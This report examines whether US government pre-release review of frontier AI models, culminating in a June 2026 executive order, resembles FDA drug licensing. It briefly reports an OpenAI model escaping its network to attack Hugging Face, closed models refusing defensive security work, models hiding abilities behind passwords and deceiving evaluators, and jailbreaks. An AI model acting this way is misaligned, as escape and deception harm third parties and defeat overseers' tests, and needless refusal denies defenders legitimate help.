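# Does US government review of frontier AI models amount to FDA-style licensing?

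## How the question arose

Since 2024 the United States government has had agreements with a few developers to test their artificial intelligence models before release. In 2026 it set up a review meant for the most capable models from any developer. President Donald Trump's administration calls this review voluntary. Critics call it licensing without the rules that normally come with a license, and some people who favor oversight want Congress to replace it with actual licensing. People on all sides compare the review to that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval a company needs before it can sell a new drug in the country. The comparison took on practical importance that summer, when the government intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers.

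### How a model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within months without changing. A trained model consists mostly of a huge set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so much of the argument about release is about who should be allowed to have them.

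Developers of the strongest American models usually provide hosted access. The model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Sam Altman (2023), who runs OpenAI, gave two reasons for this approach in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. Keeping the weights with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft protects OpenAI's intellectual property, and the company can watch for misuse and act on it. He also described releasing new models to gradually larger groups. A partner preview is a cautious form of this practice, in which the developer gives access only to organizations it has picked.

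Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI until the end of June 2026, said on the legal podcast Law, disrupted that the attraction is that "you are free to do with it as you want." His example came from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models. Krishnan said that the leading closed models refused to help with the defense because the work looked like hacking, and that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which did the job. Attackers have the same freedom as defenders, and can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing.

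Releasing a model can be hard to reverse. A developer can switch off hosted access, but a user who has already used the model to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. Publishing a model's weights is, in practice, irreversible, because copies sit on machines the developer doesn't control and an order to the developer doesn't affect those copies.

### What a government can do about it

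A government that worries about a model has roughly four tools, and people in this debate often use the name of one for another.

The government can require notice, so that a developer has to report what it is training or what its safety tests found. It can test a model by agreement with the developer, who is then free to decide what to do with the results. It can require permission, which is licensing in the proper sense, because releasing a model is illegal until officials approve it and developers who release without approval are penalized. Or it can order a recall, which forces a developer to withdraw a model already in use.

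One way to tell these apart is by what happens if the government does nothing. Under a notice rule or a testing agreement, the developer can still release the model, but under a permission rule it can't do so without approval. Recall is a separate power that a government can have without requiring permission before release, and it works only on models that someone can still switch off.

Government review is hard to classify when companies do more than the law requires. If no statute requires permission but no developer dares to release a model without the federal government's informal approval, the result is de facto licensing.

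### Licensing before 2026

The licensing idea got its first big public hearing in the US on May 16, 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses which rules they would write if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said he wanted a new agency that would license the development of AI "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted outside experts to audit models, and he wanted models to pass tests before deployment, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape.

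Altman was a little softer in his written testimony, where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability. Registration might mean only notifying the government.

Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, made the FDA comparison. He proposed that developers make a safety case, an argument that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, and that qualified outsiders check it before the model reached about a hundred million people. He also asked for a nimble agency that would keep monitoring models after release and could "call things back". Senator Lindsey Graham preferred the comparison with nuclear power, where nobody can just decide to build a plant. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, though when Graham pressed her she allowed that some tools might need a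 license. The law firm Pillsbury listed senators from both parties as supporters of a federal AI agency, including Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define what it regulated. Altman said the easy way would be to require a license for models above a certain amount of computing power. He thought a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be better, but conceded that it would be harder to write. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for the models of 2023.

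By early 2024, the phrase "an FDA for AI" was common enough for Mangu-Ward (2024) to argue against the idea in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, in an article titled *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*. She asked why politicians would find the way forward first if the best technologists could not see it.

Congress passed no licensing law, but President Joe Biden imposed a weaker requirement, that developers notify the government. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report their training plans, the measures protecting their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about securing what the national defense needs. Until the department set a better definition,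 the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The order thus used Altman's easy answer, a computing threshold, at least to begin with. Section 4.2 did not require developers to wait for a government reply before releasing a model.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration complained that making companies submit their safety tests was too burdensome and bad for innovation.

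Testing by agreement continued under the Trump administration. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. These provided for access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The new name suggested a retreat,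 but by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that officials could see what the models could do without them.

### Mythos and the "FDA drug"

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was extremely good at hacking and that the company did not intend to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In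 Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

Anthropic gave the model to a set of launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. This would let defenders fix problems first. The company would not offer broader access to models of this class until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

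No law required any of this. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and Anthropic chose who got it. On Law, disrupted, Krishnan recalled that the administration learned of the model a week or perhaps two before the announcement. There is some irony here, because the discovery of software flaws was one of the subjects on which Biden's order had made developers report their test results. Had the order still stood, and had Mythos passed its computing threshold, the government would have had a right to those results. (Whether they would have arrived sooner is harder to say.)

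Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and after talks collapsed in February, defense officials declared the company a supply-chain risk. Yet other parts of the government now wanted to use Mythos to test their own systems. Restraint by one company also could not limit access to such capabilities for long. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos and Chinese developers were racing to catch up.

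On May 4 the *New York Times* reported that the White House was weighing an executive order on vetting AI models before release. A working group of executives and officials would develop the options. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) relayed one option, which would put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge of the review, though a bad result would not necessarily block a model. Hatheway argued that a safety system that depends on which chief executive is in charge is no system at all, but that a review by intelligence officials under the companies' influence would be no better. On May 5 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That day in the *Times*, Sorkin, Warner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Behind the White House's Potential Rethink on A.I* whether AI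 models should have an equivalent of the FDA.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, seemed to describe FDA-style licensing. On May 6 he told Fox Business that the White House was studying "possibly an executive order to give a clear roadmap to everybody". He said future models that create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He thought it "really quite likely" that the testing would extend to every AI company. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) noted that he left it unclear whether the testing would be mandatory. Taken literally, though, a requirement to prove safety before release means that developers need permission to release a model.

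The rest of the White House resisted taking the remark literally. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) collects the reporting on what followed. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly played down the remark. David Sacks had been Trump's AI adviser until March and still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. He argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within six months anyway, so the sensible response was to harden American systems and leave American companies alone. A clause was added to the draft order stating that it should not be read as a mandatory license, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. On May 21, with executives already invited to the signing, Trump postponed it and said the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. He signed an order on June 2, according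 to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). It asks developers to share new models voluntarily, for up to 30 days.

Krishnan gave the most direct denial. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the *Financial Times* in a July 3 interview quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He argued that a central agency that made developers hire "a team of lawyers" for every release would slow AI progress, and said such an agency was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". By then the government had forced Anthropic to pull a model and had paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

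Hassett and Krishnan sound as if they contradict each other because they had different parts of the FDA in mind. Hassett borrowed the principle that a product must be shown to be safe before it goes on sale, while Krishnan was rejecting the process of applications, lawyers and months of waiting. A government could drop that process and still block a release. In the podcast conversation, recorded on July 28 after he had left office, Krishnan said that the administration did not want red tape but would not stand by in the face of threats to national infrastructure. When the host asked whether the government could look at a model and block it, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot" because the companies and the government had been cooperating so well.

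Developers might cooperate in this way whether they are free to decline the review or afraid to. The difference lies in what would happen to a developer that wanted to release a finished frontier model despite the government's objections.

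## How the FDA approves a drug, and how far the comparison holds

The drug approval process that Hassett invoked can take more than ten years, most of them before a company asks for permission to sell the drug. The details matter because a government can copy only some parts of the process.

### One drug, step by step

Suppose a company has a compound that lowers blood pressure in animals and wants to sell it as a pill. Before testing it on people, the company must file an investigational new drug application, which contains its animal test results and a plan for human trials. According to the FDA's own account of drug review, the agency then decides whether it is reasonably safe to test the compound on people, and a local review board must also review the trial. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the company can begin.

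Testing on people usually has three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, mostly healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with high blood pressure take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 can involve thousands of patients. Researchers randomly assign them to the new pill, a placebo or an existing treatment, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. The trials together can take as long as a decade, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a comparable process for frontier AI models.

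The company then files a new drug application, which is supposed to give a full account of the drug, according to the FDA's *How do I go about getting a drug approved?* The application covers the trials, the animal studies, the ingredients, what the drug does in the body, and how the factory makes and packages it.

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*New drugs*) bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The company has to supply full reports of its studies, and the FDA can refuse approval because the evidence is weak, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

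The evidence has to show that the drug is safe for the use on its label, which in practice means safe enough given what it does for the patient. An FDA lawyer once said that if thalidomide, a sedative that caused terrible birth defects, "cured leukemia, it would be on the market today", as Seidman (1977) reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. (The lawyer was nearly right. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another cancer of the blood.)

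The company also needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Congress's *Public Law 87-781* (1962) defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials. For some serious illnesses, it will accept a surrogate endpoint, according to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. This is a measurement, such as tumor size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as living longer.

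Section 505 gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. In practice, the agency works to deadlines set in agreements it has negotiated with the industry since 1992, under which companies pay fees and the FDA commits to faster reviews. It aims to decide most standard applications within ten months and priority ones within six, but if it misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. The fees came to about $2.4 billion in 2024, slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for the safety of medical products, according to *Certified Safe*.

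If an application falls short, the FDA sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company can run another trial and resubmit, take the dispute to more senior officials, or ask for a formal hearing. If the FDA then issues a final order refusing approval, the company has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The judges accept the agency's findings of fact as long as substantial evidence supports them, so a company usually does better to run another trial.

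After approving a drug, the FDA can still withdraw approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, but it must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as amended, also allows withdrawal for inadequate manufacturing controls or for refusing to let officials check the company's records. When a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately. A company that sells a drug without ever applying for approval commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offense and up to three years for a repeat offense or one committed with intent to defraud. The government can also seize the stock.

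### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Most of these powers date from two disasters. In the summer of 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, mainly for children with strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Supporters of AI regulation still cite the story, as Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* does, because a basic safety test would have caught the problem and no law required one.

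The 1938 act required a company to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it was much less strict than the present system. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180, the application took effect automatically and the company could start selling. The agency also couldn't require evidence that the drug worked.

In 1960, an American manufacturer applied under that law to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, held up the application because the company had not tested the drug properly, and during the delay reports of deformed babies came in from abroad. But the law allowed companies to distribute unapproved drugs as experiments, with practically no supervision. By Seidman's account, more than 2.5 million tablets had gone to 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy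 gave birth to ten deformed babies.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. These put human trials under FDA supervision, required evidence of effectiveness as well as safety, and ended the rule that a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. But *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) notes that Congress would probably not have acted on this issue without the scandal.

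The new rules might not even have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who thought the rules would not have stopped it. Their argument depends on which strain of rodent the required tests would have used. If they were right, Kelsey's delay protected Americans more than any particular test did.

### Six tests

Six features of this process can serve as tests for any other regime that people compare to it.

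| Test | How drug approval meets it |
|---|---|
| Ban by default | Nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it |
| Burden of proof on the applicant | The company supplies the evidence, and a gap in it is reason enough to refuse |
| Published standard | Safety for the labeled use, and substantial evidence of effectiveness |
| Deadline | 180 days in the statute; six or ten months under the fee agreements |
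| Reasoned decision open to appeal | A letter listing deficiencies, then a hearing, then a federal appeals court |
| Penalty for release without approval | Prison, fines and seizure of the stock |

The ban and the penalty make a regime licensing, however badly the government runs it. The other four features constrain the officials who grant the licenses. A published standard prevents them from inventing a requirement after they have seen the product, a deadline limits how long they can take to decide, and an appeal lets someone else catch a mistake or a grudge. The burden of proof fits this group slightly less well, since it mainly makes approval harder for the applicant to get. But it also ties the decision to evidence the applicant has filed, so a court can check the decision against that evidence.

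So a government can license without being much like the FDA. An official who can forbid a release without following a published standard, meeting a deadline or explaining the decision has more freedom than any drug reviewer. A review that developers can legally skip isn't licensing, even if it has clear standards and strict deadlines.

### What the 1962 law cost

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that harms people or by delaying one that would have helped them. Doctors can often identify patients injured by a bad drug, but it is harder to identify those who died waiting for a good one.

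This affects how officials behave, because those who want to avoid criticism have a good reason to delay approving a drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. He said hearings criticizing approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the FDA had not tried to count them.

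Peltzman, an economist, tried to measure how much the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a single chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He then fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, in which the number of new drugs depended on the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the amendments.

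Peltzman's evidence suggested that losing those drugs mattered. He reasoned that if advertising had been selling useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out and demand would have fallen within a few years, but it hardly fell. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs and about $50 million from weaker price competition. He put their savings on ineffective drugs at $100–150 million at most, and probably less than half of that. On balance, the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions would have.

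One of his own checks is more favorable to the law than his conclusion. Using American Medical Association evaluations, and deliberately erring on the harsh side, he classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than the alternatives, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share halved, but with numbers this small the change could be due to chance, and he calculated that waste made up about the same fraction of the drugs' value in both periods.

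A bigger weakness is that Peltzman attributes everything his model can't explain to the law, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Advances in toxicology made testing more expensive, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control because its drug companies resembled the American ones but worked under very different regulation. Peltzman had made a rougher comparison of the same kind. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of ideas would not produce that gap, so the law probably caused a good part of the decline, but Peltzman's data can't support his claim that it caused all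 of it.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the two countries drug by drug and concluded that American patients had lost more than they gained from the extra caution. The FDA at first denied that the United States lacked any valuable drug, but the director of its Bureau of Drugs retracted that denial in 1974. FDA staff told Seidman that part of the problem was one official who could block heart and circulation drugs and distrusted whatever the companies told him. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new drugs in that category, which would have included the imaginary blood-pressure pill. The statute didn't require the FDA to hold these drugs back, but Congress had removed the automatic approval that would once have forced a decision.

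Peltzman's figures are only a rough guide to AI. He measured the cost of adding an effectiveness requirement and closer control of trials to the 1938 law, which already required companies to show that their drugs were safe. Hassett spoke only of proving that models are safe, which is nearer to the 1938 law, and Peltzman did not estimate what that law cost. His article also leaves out the effect of the amendments on drug safety. He covered that in a separate study, which Seidman considered highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

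More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that the FDA's quick approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, both for health and for the wider economy. A pandemic is an extreme case, and delaying an ordinary pill by a month does far less harm. But the paper also found that many patients waiting for an approved treatment, and not only in pandemics, use substitutes that the FDA doesn't regulate and that may be neither safe nor effective. A count of the harmful drugs kept off the market therefore overstates how much the FDA protects patients.

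### Where a model is unlike a drug

The comparison between drugs and software predates ChatGPT. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. His examples included IBM's Watson, which answered "Toronto" to a quiz question about American cities, and a Tesla that may have failed to brake for a truck. The engineers could not say for certain what had gone wrong in either case.

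Tutt argued that, as with drugs, buyers can't judge such algorithms without expert help, injuries are hard to trace to their cause, and those injuries may be severe. Lawsuits would therefore come too late. Congress gave the FDA each new power after people had died. Tutt expected the regulation of algorithms to follow the same pattern, and he wanted an agency for them to exist before the first disaster.

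All of that applies to frontier models. But Tutt's agency would judge whether an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use. That standard suits the blood-pressure pill, which has one use and an effect anyone can measure with a cuff, and it makes sense for a self-driving car. It is hard to apply to a model that writes software, answers medical questions and finds security flaws, because the model has no single intended use.

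Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell made this objection in their 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?". *Certified Safe* quotes their description of a mismatch between AI and "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" where approval regulation works. Aviation regulators can require that the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a space launch stay below 0.0001. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for a language model. It is also hard to list requirements that would together show that a model is ready for release. *Certified Safe* counts this among the deepest problems with its own proposal, because regulators can't test for a danger they haven't thought of.

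Defenders of approval reply that a regulator doesn't need exact numbers. It could require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and refuse any model whose risk is above a clearly unacceptable level. The uses of a drug are also less limited than the objection implies. The FDA approves drugs even though doctors can then prescribe them for almost anything. An AI regulator could likewise ignore most uses and test for a few dangerous abilities, the kind of rule Altman preferred in 2023.

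AI models also change after release, whereas a pill sold today contains the same chemical as the one in the trial. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards a month later. A dishonest developer could get one model certified and then serve customers another. Drug regulators already deal with changing products, which partly answers this objection. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve a medical device together with a plan for later changes, so the maker needn't apply again for each one. Carpenter and Ezell also observe that drug companies make most of their money on new products, which gives them a strong reason to behave well with the agency that will judge the next one. The incentive should be at least as strong in AI, where a leading model can fall behind within a year.

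Unlike an unapproved pill sitting in a warehouse, a model can also do damage before its release. Thieves might copy the weights, engineers might use the model internally without telling anyone, or it might break out of the company's network, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. A review just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

Thalidomide harmed people in the United States without ever being on sale there, so in 1962 Congress required permission before drugs could be tested on people. *Certified Safe* proposes applying the same idea to AI. A developer would need authorization before training any model above a high computing threshold, and the regulator would monitor the training. Secret use inside the company would still be hard to detect, so the proposal also calls for protecting whistleblowers.

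Drug law helps least with the fact that models have adversaries. Patients don't try to turn a blood-pressure pill into a poison, but people do search for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. By 2024 researchers were publishing new ones every month, so a finding that the safeguards work may be out of date soon after the regulator signs it. The tests are also less reliable than a drug trial. Researchers have shown that a model's ability can stay hidden until someone enters a password, and in some experiments models have deceived their evaluators. A regulator can repeat tests in secret, keep monitoring after release and withdraw its approval, but withdrawing approval can't bring back weights that have already been published.

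Congress could still copy the legal structure of drug approval, since a ban, a penalty, a deadline and a right of appeal don't depend on pharmacology. The published standard and the burden of proof are harder to copy, because a developer can't prove its case until someone decides what counts as proof. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification", in which a company completes the required list and the exercise distracts from enforcement of existing law.

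The FDA also began without a developed standard. When the drug company Parke-Davis introduced a form of epinephrine in 1938, it submitted a 27-page report, mostly about safety. Its 1962 application for a contraceptive ran to 12,370 pages, and its 1968 application for the anesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

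## The June 2026 executive order on voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on June 2, 2026. It has fewer than 1,200 words, and much of it concerns defense against hackers. Section 2 requires agencies to strengthen federal computer systems and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 4 requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3, which is a few paragraphs long, covers the review of new models.

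### What section 3 sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three agencies 60 days to build a testing process and a framework for using it. The agencies are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying for the Pentagon; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks.

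The test is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves the threshold to the NSA director, General Joshua Rudd, who must consult several other officials before setting it. On a strict reading, the order lets him set only the threshold, but Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reads it as also giving him the final say on which models meet it. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the scores and the threshold are secret, so nobody outside the government can check whether a model meets it.

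The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment agencies usually invite on a new standard. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), a set of notes on the order by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, James Sanders calls the secrecy unusual. Evaluators often hide their test questions, but they routinely publish methods and results. His colleague Vivek Chilukuri adds that the order provides no way to settle a disagreement between a developer and the government over whether a model is covered.

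Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and choose jointly with the government which trusted partners get the model early. Section 3 does not require developers to do any of this. It also does not require officials to reach a decision about the model, or developers to wait for one. The 30-day limit therefore applies to the government's access, whereas the FDA's deadlines limit how long the agency can take to decide.

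The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen falls outside the review if it is mediocre at hacking, whereas Biden's order had set a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The review also applies only to models a developer plans to release. Developers use their own models internally, often for research, and Sanders thinks the order could nudge them to keep more of their model use internal.

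Like most executive orders, this one states, in section 5(c), that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer who disputes a designation, or whose secrets leak during testing, would therefore have to find another law to sue under.

### When the 30 days run

The order counts the 30 days back from a developer's planned release of a model to "other trusted partners", but many reports counted from the public release. The Associated Press story by O'Brien (2026), *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, said the vetting would last up to a month before models became public, and CNAS made the same mistake in the introduction to its careful notes. The error may have started with Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which said on May 20 that the draft asked for models at least 90 days before public release. The draft that leaked soon afterwards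 said "up to" 90 days and counted back from the release to partners.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to banks and software companies on September 1 and to the public on November 1. Under the order, the government's access would begin on August 2 at the earliest and could end before the banks get access. The developer might then spend two months retraining the model and adding safeguards, but the order provides no second review for the version the public gets. It also doesn't say how to count the days if a developer releases a model to the public without giving it to partners first.

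This design is better suited to giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, than to certifying a product. The government gets access first, then helps choose who gets it next. It had already been influencing that choice informally. In May, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described press reports that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" and noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a nearly equal model, had not received the same scrutiny. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organizations.

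### From the May draft to the signed text

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full draft that Trump declined to sign on May 21. The signed order cuts the government's access from the draft's 90 days to 30. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The draft named only the director of NIST, who works under the secretary. Section 3 is otherwise almost unchanged.

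The draft already contained section 3(c), the disclaimer about mandatory licensing, in the same words. The disclaimer's supporters had therefore won it before June, although CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes it as though it were one of that month's concessions to industry. Those supporters included Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Some officials had wanted a mandatory scheme, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early draft that would have created one.

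Trump cancelled the signing of the order, which was already voluntary, after speaking with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a derogatory term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that the callers had allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Meta and xAI were both developing advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft.

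In public, Trump cited his fear for the American lead over China. (Politico had a less grand explanation, which Gizmodo repeats: the chief executives couldn't make it to the ceremony and would have sent subordinates.)

Görgen points out that the draft's text didn't support Trump's fear, since nobody had to submit a model. But Sacks was worried about how companies would behave. According to Politico's account, as relayed by Kahn, he told Trump that even voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licensing regime and slow down releases. If developers don't dare to skip the review, 90 days is a serious delay. After the signing, Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could comply without postponing releases. The cut matters that much only if developers comply. Sacks, the most influential opponent of licensing, thus seems to have assumed that they would not feel free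 to decline.

### Spy agencies or Commerce

Officials had also spent May fighting over who should do the testing. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) describes a proposal by the national cyber director for an evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. The Commerce Department wanted its own body, CAISI, to stay in charge. CAISI took the announcement of its new testing agreements off its website within days of posting it, because of what the *Washington Post* called "sensitivity" at the White House.

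The case for the spy agencies is that they know how real attacks work. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have the classified information or the advanced hacking skills found elsewhere in the government. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access to advanced models. But CAISI had more experience testing models, and Uren points out that the NSA does not specialize in biological and chemical weapons. He wanted intelligence officials to take part without running the whole process.

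Görgen's objection is more about accountability than skill. The FDA invites public comment on its rules and answers to the courts, while intelligence agencies keep their work secret by default and answer mainly to congressional committees. Moving the review to intelligence agencies therefore makes it less like drug approval, even if they are better at testing.

The order mostly favored the intelligence agencies. The NSA director sets the threshold in consultation with several departments, including Commerce, and the text never mentions CAISI. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a co-lead, and thought that giving an intelligence agency the central role might deter allies who were considering American models. On June 26, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised reports in *CAISI Letter* that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its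 evaluations. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. Because the NSA's results are secret, outsiders would have even less information about the models without CAISI's reports.

### What each side made of it

The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Sacks went further, writing on X that the order would apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" such as Mythos, and not to incremental versions of existing models. He said participants in the White House discussions had agreed on this limit, but the order doesn't include it. Sanders notes that if the NSA keeps its threshold fixed, more and more models will pass it as the technology improves. The order will therefore stay as narrow as Sacks described only if the NSA raises the threshold over time.

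Anthropic called the order an important step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right", according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Both companies were already sharing models with CAISI, so the order requested little new from them.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also welcomed it as a step in the right direction. But in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) he said that voluntary frameworks were not enough, and asked for mandatory review with the power to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. In a poll of Republican voters that his institute had released in May, 87% wanted the government to have such a power. (It is hard to imagine many people objecting to a question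 worded like that.)

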